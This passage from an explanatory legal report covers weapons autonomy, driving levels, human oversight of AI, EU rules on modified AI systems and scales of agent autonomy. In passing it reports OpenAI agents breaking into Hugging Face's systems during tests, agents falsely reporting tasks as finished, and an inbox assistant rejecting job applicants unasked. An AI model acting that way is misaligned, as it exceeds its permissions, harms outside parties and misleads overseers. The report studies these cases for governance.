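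The best argument for such liability is that Hugging Face could not inspect OpenAI's test or refuse to take part, while OpenAI could have isolated its agents better. Liability would also give developers a financial reason to prevent break-ins. It might discourage companies from testing, since the break-ins happened during tests meant to discover dangerous abilities. But a company that tests less will know less about the models it releases, and the draft would also make it liable for what they do to outsiders after release. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to divide the cost when a customer has given an agent permissions that the developer advised against.

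The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation for defective products under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective agent destroyed someone's family photographs, that person could claim under the directive, but a company whose servers the agent broke into would have to rely on other law.

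## Does a person's approval keep a system in the lighter category?

A landmine with a tripwire works like a spring gun, but with explosives instead of a shotgun. A soldier can also set off some of the same explosives by hand, so comparing the two methods shows how much a human trigger matters in law when the harm is the same. Driving and medicine offer similar comparisons.

### Mines and the soldier with a switch

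The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. It defines them as mines meant to go off because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and powerful enough to kill, injure or disable someone. The definition also covers home-made mines, as the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out in a working paper (ICRC, 2019).

The Claymore is a plastic case that blasts about 700 steel balls in one direction. If soldiers connect it to a tripwire, the Convention bans it because the victim sets it off. If a soldier fires it with a hand-held switch, it falls outside the Convention's definition because the explosion requires "a human decision", as EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines* puts it. The soldier must still obey the ordinary laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians.

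A small change can therefore move the same object into the banned category. Canada's law on the Convention (Department of Justice Canada) covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to explode in this way, so adding the tripwire is enough. Australia similarly treats anti-vehicle mines as banned if their fuses are so sensitive that a person could set them off, according to a table of national positions from ICRC (2006).

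The two kinds of Claymore differ in how long they stay dangerous as well as in whether a person sets them off. A mine with a tripwire can still explode decades after the soldiers leave, while one with a hand switch is much less likely to explode once nobody is holding the switch. The ban therefore addresses both the lasting danger and the lack of a decision about each victim.

It also has a military drawback, since an army cannot post a soldier beside every mine on a long border. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Convention between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

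### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers most weapons that can find targets, but not mines. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though it may track them, steer towards them and choose when to fire.

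An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones do not need this review.

| Weapon | What the operator does | Category | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that flies into a tank the operator picked | Selects the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
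| Ship's gun that shoots down a sudden wave of missiles | Can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| The same drone with no radio link | Nothing after launch | Autonomous | Yes |

The right to stop a weapon is not enough to avoid the review, because an operator who must act to prevent an attack may be distracted or too slow. A weapon that needs approval does not attack if the operator does nothing. The exemption for the ship's gun makes sense because the gun fires at objects and the crew may have only seconds to respond.

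The directive also requires every system to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that this requirement does not mean someone must approve each attack. A commander can assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The owner of a spring gun also decided in advance, but a commander has to follow the law of war, and the weapon must stop or ask for further input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area.

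Operating procedures can keep a very capable weapon in the lighter category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can recognise and track targets by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. The company or the military could remove that step without giving the drone any new ability.

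Approval can also become outdated. In another of Just Security's examples, a commander approves a drone attack on a group of tanks spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes before launch, but the tanks scatter before the drones reach them. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the group. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and the new version could settle such cases.

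In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that criminal rules based on intent fit such cases badly because the operators chose a type of target, not a victim. Others reply that whoever launches such a weapon remains responsible for taking precautions. That is a good reason to hold a commander responsible for a reckless launch, but a weaker one when the drone fails in a way the commander could not have foreseen.

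Governments have not agreed on a treaty. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for bans and restrictions, warning that machines were close to targeting people autonomously, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Seven countries then proposed starting negotiations at a November conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

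The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3.30 a.m. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also describes the agreement as softened.

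### Drivers who watch and drivers who may look away

Most rules on automated driving use the levels that SAE International, an engineering association, defines in its standard J3016. At Level 2, software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at once. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driving seat may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment.

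Level 2 and Level 3 cars can make the same movements. The level depends on the role the manufacturer designed for the driver, so a company can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, even though it can steer through city streets and stop at traffic lights. California requires a special permit to put Level 3 cars on public roads, but not to sell Level 2 cars.

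Drivers do not always supervise as the category assumes. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system that was also Level 2. The agency had found 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot allowed the car to do.

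Courts can still hold the manufacturer partly responsible. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Florida reached down for his dropped phone, and his car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025 a jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance when responsibility moves to a company. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel this way safely and legally. The safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

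Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, has not committed an offence. The regulator can instead investigate the company, fine it, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it must provide.

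The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives enough warning. After that, the ordinary driving offences apply again. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator takes on further duties, such as responding to breakdowns. An injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier Act, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the company. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

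A Level 2 car stays outside this system however well it steers. This is reasonable if the driver really prevents crashes, but it leaves the driver with the tedious job of watching and most of the legal risk. It also lets a company sell nearly the same technology with fewer duties. The British Act limits one way of exploiting this by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without monitoring.

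### A doctor who gradually steps back

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

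The 101st patient may receive the same cream from the same software as the 100th, but no doctor has to approve it first. The software's power to act stays the same while its autonomy increases in steps. Utah therefore does not have to make a permanent choice between a tool that advises doctors and one that replaces them.

Checking the software on a hundred patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if it made no mistakes in the first 100 cases, its true error rate could be almost 3%, because software with that rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting 100 cases right in a row. After 500 correct cases, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. These figures hold only if the physicians notice every mistake.

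Next-day review suits acne creams because a doctor who finds a mistake can usually tell the patient to stop using the cream. It would be much less useful for insulin doses, and reviewing a weapon's choice of target afterwards cannot help the person it hit.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with what they believed was advice from an AI. The researchers had chosen the advice themselves and made it wrong for 12 of the last 40 scans. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the advice was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Being able to see every scan and free to disagree did not prevent this drop in accuracy. However, the experiment did not put patients at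 risk, and the participants may have taken more care in a real clinic.

Supervision can also weaken with practice. In *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them driving. Ten had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane and control its speed. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without it. The group was small, and the study measured attention rather than crashes, but the result fits what NHTSA found.

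Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, with the help of software that scores the risk from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them good grounds for doubting a score. The study showed that they did not follow the software blindly, but it could not show that they always made the right decision.

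*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Requiring a person's approval may therefore prevent fewer mistakes as AI improves, because people will more often overrule correct advice.

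### Oversight as a cover for bad software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed software, because an agency can defend a system it should never have bought by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the employee may get the blame instead of the agency or the developer.

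Green would make the agency justify using the software at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the software. But it could delay useful systems, and some evidence about oversight is available only after people start using a system, which is a reason for a staged trial like Utah's.

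The main reply to Green is that many failures come from bad working conditions, not from human review itself. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the report. Reviewers need enough time, information beyond the machine's answer, and the authority to reject that answer without being punished.

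The mammography experiment suggests that even these conditions may not be enough. One remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the system's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar techniques with 199 people and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that wants quick decisions may be tempted to drop them.

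### What Article 14 requires

Under the EU's data protection rules, genuine human review can take a decision out of the "solely automated" category, although the SCHUFA judgment limits this when lenders rely heavily on a score. The AI Act mostly treats oversight as an extra duty rather than a reason to remove a system from the high-risk category. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as credit-scoring software, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

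The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

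These duties cover information and authority fairly well, but they set no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider might add a warning about automation bias to the instructions, but a warning alone may do little to change people's behavior. Regulators could ask for better evidence, such as a test in which the provider plants known mistakes and counts how many reviewers find.

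Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. The second person may simply agree if they know the first has confirmed the match, so the check will work best when each compares the faces without seeing the other's answer.

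## What happens to the category when an update adds a new ability?

Suppose the owner of an office building buys a camera system that films the entrance and alerts a guard when someone appears there at night. Two years later, a software update lets the system unlock the doors for employees it recognises. The cameras and locks are the same as before, but a wrong match can now let a stranger in.

The manufacturer classified the camera before selling it, when it was only a sensing system. It could also have gained the ability to act through an accessory, or because a security firm connected it to another company's door controls. EU law deals with such changes mainly through "substantial modification", a change important enough that the law treats the result as a new product.

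The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, gives a general test for when a changed product counts as a new one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out its three conditions: (1) the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee; (2) it changes the hazard or increases the risk; and (3) someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The new product needs a new assessment, but nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. If the camera's manufacturer never considered door control, the update would probably meet these conditions. However, the Blue Guide is not binding, and several laws have their own definitions.

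### Machines that change after sale

A fixed camera is not machinery, but a motorised door is, so an update that lets the camera open one may modify the door. Article 3(16) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets four conditions for a substantial modification:

1. Someone changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
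3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the door used to open only when someone pressed a button. After the update, it swings open as soon as the camera recognises an employee, and it may hit a visitor on the other side. The change is substantial if the door needs another sensor and the installer has to alter the safety control system to use it, but not if the existing sensors stop the door in time.

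The fourth condition makes the definition narrow. An update might raise a patrol robot's top speed, so it would hit people harder. The robot does not need a new assessment if staff training and warning signs are enough to deal with the extra risk. Fitting it with a heavy arm that could tip it over is more likely to require one. Some limit makes sense, because factories often adjust their machines and reassessing them after every change would be expensive. But this limit depends on the kind of protection the machine needs, which is a poor measure of how badly it could hurt someone.

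Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A security firm that connects the camera to the door could therefore become the door's legal manufacturer, and would then have to assess the door and declare that it complies. Private users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. Importers and distributors face a lower threshold, because they become the manufacturer if they make any change that might affect a product's compliance.

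Some accessories, called "interchangeable equipment," have their own rules. These are devices, other than tools, that an operator attaches to a machine already in use to change its function or add a new one. A company that sells a sweeping unit for patrol robots would probably have to assess the unit first, even if attaching it doesn't substantially modify the robot.

### The AI Act and the new provider

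Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to an AI system after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that was assessed. The change need not create a new physical hazard. A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment.

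Article 25 determines who is responsible. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

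The result for the camera depends on what it did before and who changes it.

| Camera at sale | Later change | Result under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects people without identifying them; not high-risk | The manufacturer's update unlocks a door for registered employees who step up to the camera | Still not high-risk |
| The same camera | The building's owner adds software that identifies everyone crossing the lobby and opens doors for some of them | High-risk, and the owner becomes the provider |
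| Searches recordings for known offenders; high-risk | The manufacturer's update also unlocks doors for employees | Substantial modification, unless the initial assessment covered it; the manufacturer remains the provider |

The owner in the lobby example becomes a provider because the software identifies people from a distance, and this would be true even if the software opened no doors. For the camera that searches recordings, unlocking doors matters because it is a new purpose. It may also affect the accuracy requirement, since a match good enough to give a detective a lead may be too weak to open a door.

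Providers have some control over which changes count as foreseen. If a provider assessed door control before the first sale, switching it on later is not a substantial modification. This rule is reasonable if the provider actually tested the feature, but it also rewards providers for listing many future abilities in the first assessment. Authorities can limit this by checking whether the test results support the list.

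When a third party becomes the provider, the original provider must give it the information and technical access it reasonably needs. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that a separate duty on suppliers of components has no such exception, so a company that forbids the change may still have to help. The Act also does not seem to require the third party to tell the original provider about the change, so the camera's manufacturer might never learn that its product now opens doors.

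A series of small updates is harder to classify. Updates might let the camera first detect people, then recognise employees, then suggest that the guard unlock the door, and finally unlock it without the guard. Each step may look minor compared with the one before. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would burden companies. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. The check would be easier to justify if it covered only systems that had gained a new power to act, since most routine updates would then be exempt.

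A system's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it. In an example from the same paper, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they get worse afterwards. The alarm is more sensitive for patients with high risk scores. A planned update then makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system's software is unchanged, but it now receives scores that its developers did not test it with, and it may miss a patient who is getting worse. The update is probably not a substantial modification of the scoring system, and it is unclear who should reassess the two systems together.

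### When the update lets hackers in

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification much as the AI Act does, but in terms of cybersecurity. Under the draft guidance Schnurr describes, it matters whether an update enables new kinds of attack or makes known risks more likely or more serious. A hacker who took over the original camera could watch the entrance, but after the update could also open the door. Unless the manufacturer's risk assessment anticipated this, the update would probably be a substantial modification. A company that makes the change itself and sells the modified camera takes on the manufacturer's duties.

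Cameras sold before 11 December 2027 must meet the Act's main security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. Adding door control to an old camera could therefore bring it under those requirements.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies only to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

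Under the 1985 directive, manufacturers can escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they first supplied the product. The new Directive keeps this defence but removes it for some defects that arise while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. These include defects caused by a software update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification. A manufacturer that can supply updates can keep control for years after the sale.

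Suppose the updated camera mistakes an intruder for an employee and unlocks the door, and the intruder injures a cleaner inside. The cleaner could claim compensation from the manufacturer, even though the camera could not unlock the door when it was sold. She would have to show that the camera was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The intruder's share of the blame would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her.

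The court would consider the camera's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. It would also presume a defect if the cleaner showed that the camera did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The manufacturer could try to rebut that presumption.

A security firm that added door control without the manufacturer's consent could be liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial and the firm then supplied the modified system or put it into service. The Directive uses the definition of a substantial modification in the relevant safety law, or a test similar to the Blue Guide's if that law doesn't define it. The firm is not liable for defects in parts that its change did not affect.

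An update could also bring an older camera under the new Directive. According to the Directive's recitals, if an update substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly made available at the time of the modification. A court might therefore apply the Directive to a camera sold in 2025 that gains control of the doors in 2027.

### Agents whose abilities keep changing

The camera's update has a date and a version number, but an AI agent can gain an ability whenever someone gives it another software tool or it finds a new way to combine the tools it has. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in a high-risk agent.

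| Change | Example | Is it a substantial modification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseen adaptation | The agent picks a tool from a documented list or uses information from the current conversation | No, if the provider tested it and assessed its risks beforehand |
| Learning after release | The agent's model continues to train on its users' data | Possibly, unless the initial assessment covered it |
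| Emergent drift | The agent combines tools in unexpected ways, or its stored memories gradually alter its behaviour | Possibly, but the provider may be unable to tell |

The law firm Bristows notes that these changes can look identical from the outside. If an agent that manages an office building starts unlocking a side door every morning, it may be following a documented routine or acting on something it stored months ago. Without a record of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, the provider can't tell which.

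Testing every possible sequence of actions in advance is not realistic. An agent that can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has *k*ⁿ possible sequences, which is a million for ten tools and six steps.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways they cannot trace. The providers could not show that the agent still behaves as it did when they assessed it, so they could not meet the requirements on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The paper, from April 2026, describes this as the current legal position. The July amendments have since postponed those requirements, so for the AI Act's listed uses the conclusion will matter in practice from December 2027.

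The conclusion does not rule out every agent that adapts. The paper recommends that providers regularly save versions of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and investigate when the difference exceeds a set limit. The records must come from the systems the agent uses as well as from the agent, because researchers have found agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they had not.

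A provider could also limit the consequences of drift it fails to notice by restricting what the system can access. If the building's agent has no access to the door controls, none of its million possible sequences can unlock a door. This would not be enough for software that ranks job applicants, because drift could make its rankings unfair even if it gained no new tools.

Some agents search for tools while they work. The building's agent might find a door-control service that did not exist when its provider did the assessment. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, but a provider cannot have an agreement with a supplier it does not know about. Providers can avoid this problem by allowing only tools from an approved list, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

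The rules for AI models would not cover the new tool either. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model as a new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting the model to a door lock requires no training, so it would not make the company a new provider.

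General-purpose robots raise similar problems under the Machinery Regulation, whose basic definition of machinery refers to "a specific application". Telling a robot to carry a different box is probably ordinary use. Downloading a skill that lets it serve hot drinks is easier to describe as a digital modification, and it creates a new hazard, scalding. But if a lid on the cup deals with that risk, the modification is not substantial. If the manufacturer planned from the start to offer new skills, it must consider their risks in the first assessment, when it may not yet know what most of those skills will be.

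### Intended purpose or capability

A system's category could depend on the purpose its provider states or on what the system can do. The AI Act mostly uses purpose for its listed high-risk uses. A company knows before sale what it is selling its software for, so it can predict which rules will apply. Classifying by purpose also keeps harmless uses out of the high-risk category. Almost any capable AI assistant could rank job applicants, so a test based on that ability would put an assistant used to plan holidays in the same category as recruitment software.

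Capability is harder to disclaim than intended use. A provider can write "not for recruitment" in its terms of service, but this does not stop the assistant from comparing CVs. A capability test would also cover uses that nobody planned. But capability is difficult to measure, because the same model can do much more when a customer connects it to better tools.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's purpose depends partly on its capabilities. If a tool is marketed for almost anything, feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses can count as part of its purpose. To exclude them, the provider must set limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that widely marketed general-purpose systems are high-risk. It warns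 that the presumption may be hard to avoid, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research.

Even a provider that sets clear limits cannot foresee everything its customers' staff will do. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but some start using the assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. It is unclear when the company has changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. A low threshold for such a change would impose a provider's duties on many ordinary employers, while a high one would let software influence hiring without the checks that recruitment software needs.

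Agents can enter a high-risk area without anyone choosing to use them there. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to clear her inbox, and it compares the job applications it finds and rejects the weakest. Article 25 covers a company that modifies a system's intended purpose, but here neither the manager nor the provider decided to use the assistant for recruitment. Schnurr considers the article poorly suited to such cases and wants the Commission to clarify who is responsible.

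The European Commission's principle that providers cannot escape the rules by splitting up a system helps only partly. Under it, a company could not avoid the high-risk category by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third write the rejections. A component can stay outside the category if it is genuinely separable and does not shape the decision, such as a tool that only books interview rooms. But the principle applies only when the agents' linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose, so it may not cover the assistant that was only supposed to clear an inbox.

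Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms either to block high-risk uses through both contracts and technical limits, or to design the platform to meet the strictest requirements that its foreseeable uses would trigger. Technical limits are particularly useful when a product keeps changing. The provider and the employer may not notice when an assistant's purpose changes, but both can record when it gains permission to send rejections or open doors, and recheck its legal category before turning that permission on.

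## Where should new obligations begin?

A company that rechecks a system's legal category before giving it a new permission has to know which permissions could change that category. Legal scholars were already debating this in 2015, mostly about robots. Researchers and governments have since proposed scales and checklists for AI agents. They all disagree partly because they focus on different things, such as the machine's body, the user's role or the damage a mistake could do.

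### Whether robots are legally special

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that three qualities set robots apart from earlier technology. Robots have bodies, so their mistakes can injure people. They can behave in useful ways that nobody predicted, which he called emergence. People also respond to them a little as if they were alive. For example, Calo mentions a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a broken robot.

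Calo defined a robot as a system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act. A remote-controlled car with a camera acts, but its operator does most of the processing. Calo counted a system as acting if it changes its surroundings directly, but not if it only gives people information. He did not require a motor, though. He imagined a room in which a projected figure talks to visitors and can order takeaway food on credit, and thought it would be arbitrary to deny that this system acts.

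Calo thought a robot's body mattered because of American liability law. Courts have usually refused compensation for purely economic losses caused by software, so few people would think of suing because a word processor froze and destroyed a manuscript. Congress also protected websites from liability for what their users post. But courts have allowed claims when faulty software injured someone. A robot runs on the same kind of code as a word processor but can break someone's leg, so Calo expected these compromises to fail. He thought robots might justify systematic changes to the law and perhaps a dedicated agency.

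Jack Balkin of Yale Law School disagreed in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), arguing that a technology has no fixed essential features from which lawyers can work out the right rules. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but most people now use it mainly for other things. In Balkin's view, physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges had already decided to limit liability for economic loss. Algorithms can also lock gates, call security guards and trade shares, and a collapse in the securities markets can be a catastrophe even if nobody is hurt.

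Balkin has the better argument about harm, because the agents that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 had no bodies. His view is less helpful to a lawmaker who has to write a rule before a product goes on sale, but it does suggest how to choose a definition, since he thought the right one depends on its purpose. For example, a rule meant to prevent collisions can sensibly depend on whether a machine has wheels, but a rule against unfair refusals cannot.

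Some newer proposals again base obligations on a system having a physical body, but they consider more kinds of harm. In 2025, Jared Perlo and colleagues sorted the risks of embodied AI (AI that controls a physical machine) into physical, informational, economic and social risks. They recommended mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability. This would go further than the Machinery Regulation, under which most manufacturers assess their own robots. But lawmakers would still have to decide how much testing a robot vacuum cleaner needs compared with a humanoid robot that can lift a person.

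### Levels of autonomy

Another approach classifies a system by what the user still has to do, regardless of whether the system has a body. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2, they share the planning and the tasks. At level 3, the agent takes the lead but asks for the user's advice. At level 4, the agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action. At level 5, the user can watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency, but cannot otherwise influence it.

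The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, even when the model is very capable. Feng and his co-authors separate autonomy from agency, which they treat as depending on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. They suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. Adding a tool that can change a database would invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quick after a minor change.

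The levels alone do not measure danger. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user can let a level 4 agent earn money with one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that needs no approval. The "user" in this scale can also be another AI agent, so an agent that asks a second agent for permission counts as level 4 even if no person is involved. A law that uses these levels could prevent this by requiring the approver to be human.

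*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates agents that companies build for their own use, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can support regulation. Driving is an easier case because it is a single activity and engineers broadly agree on what it involves, but carmakers still have some choice over which level applies.

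The scales also conflict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes one scale in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and another in which the user is a "consultant" at level 3. A law that referred to "level 3 agents" without naming the scale would be unclear. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts at level 0, for systems that only observe, and reserves its top level for agents that can delegate authority to other agents. It also treats autonomy separately from permission, so an agent may be allowed to take part in a payment but not to complete it without approval.

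### A ban at the top of the scale

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) want developers to stop before the highest level of autonomy. They rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model writes. At the next level the model chooses between two paths, at the one after that it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

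Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they found no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy. In one of their examples, from 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and realised it was a false alarm. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help scientists understand human intelligence or compensate for human errors. Some also think that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system.

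The missile example is a strong argument for keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons, but a weaker one against an agent that fixes a website. The proposed line is also hard to apply. Companies already use coding agents widely, and these agents routinely write and run new code, so the scope of a ban would depend entirely on the words "beyond predefined constraints". Constraints can also fail, as they did when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, so a workable ban would have to require constraints that hold up under testing.

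### Profiles instead of a single number

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four dimensions: autonomy, goal complexity, range of tasks, and efficacy (the power to affect their surroundings). They argue that without gradations, regulators will apply the same standards to very different agents, creating needless barriers for some and leaving gaps in the oversight of others.

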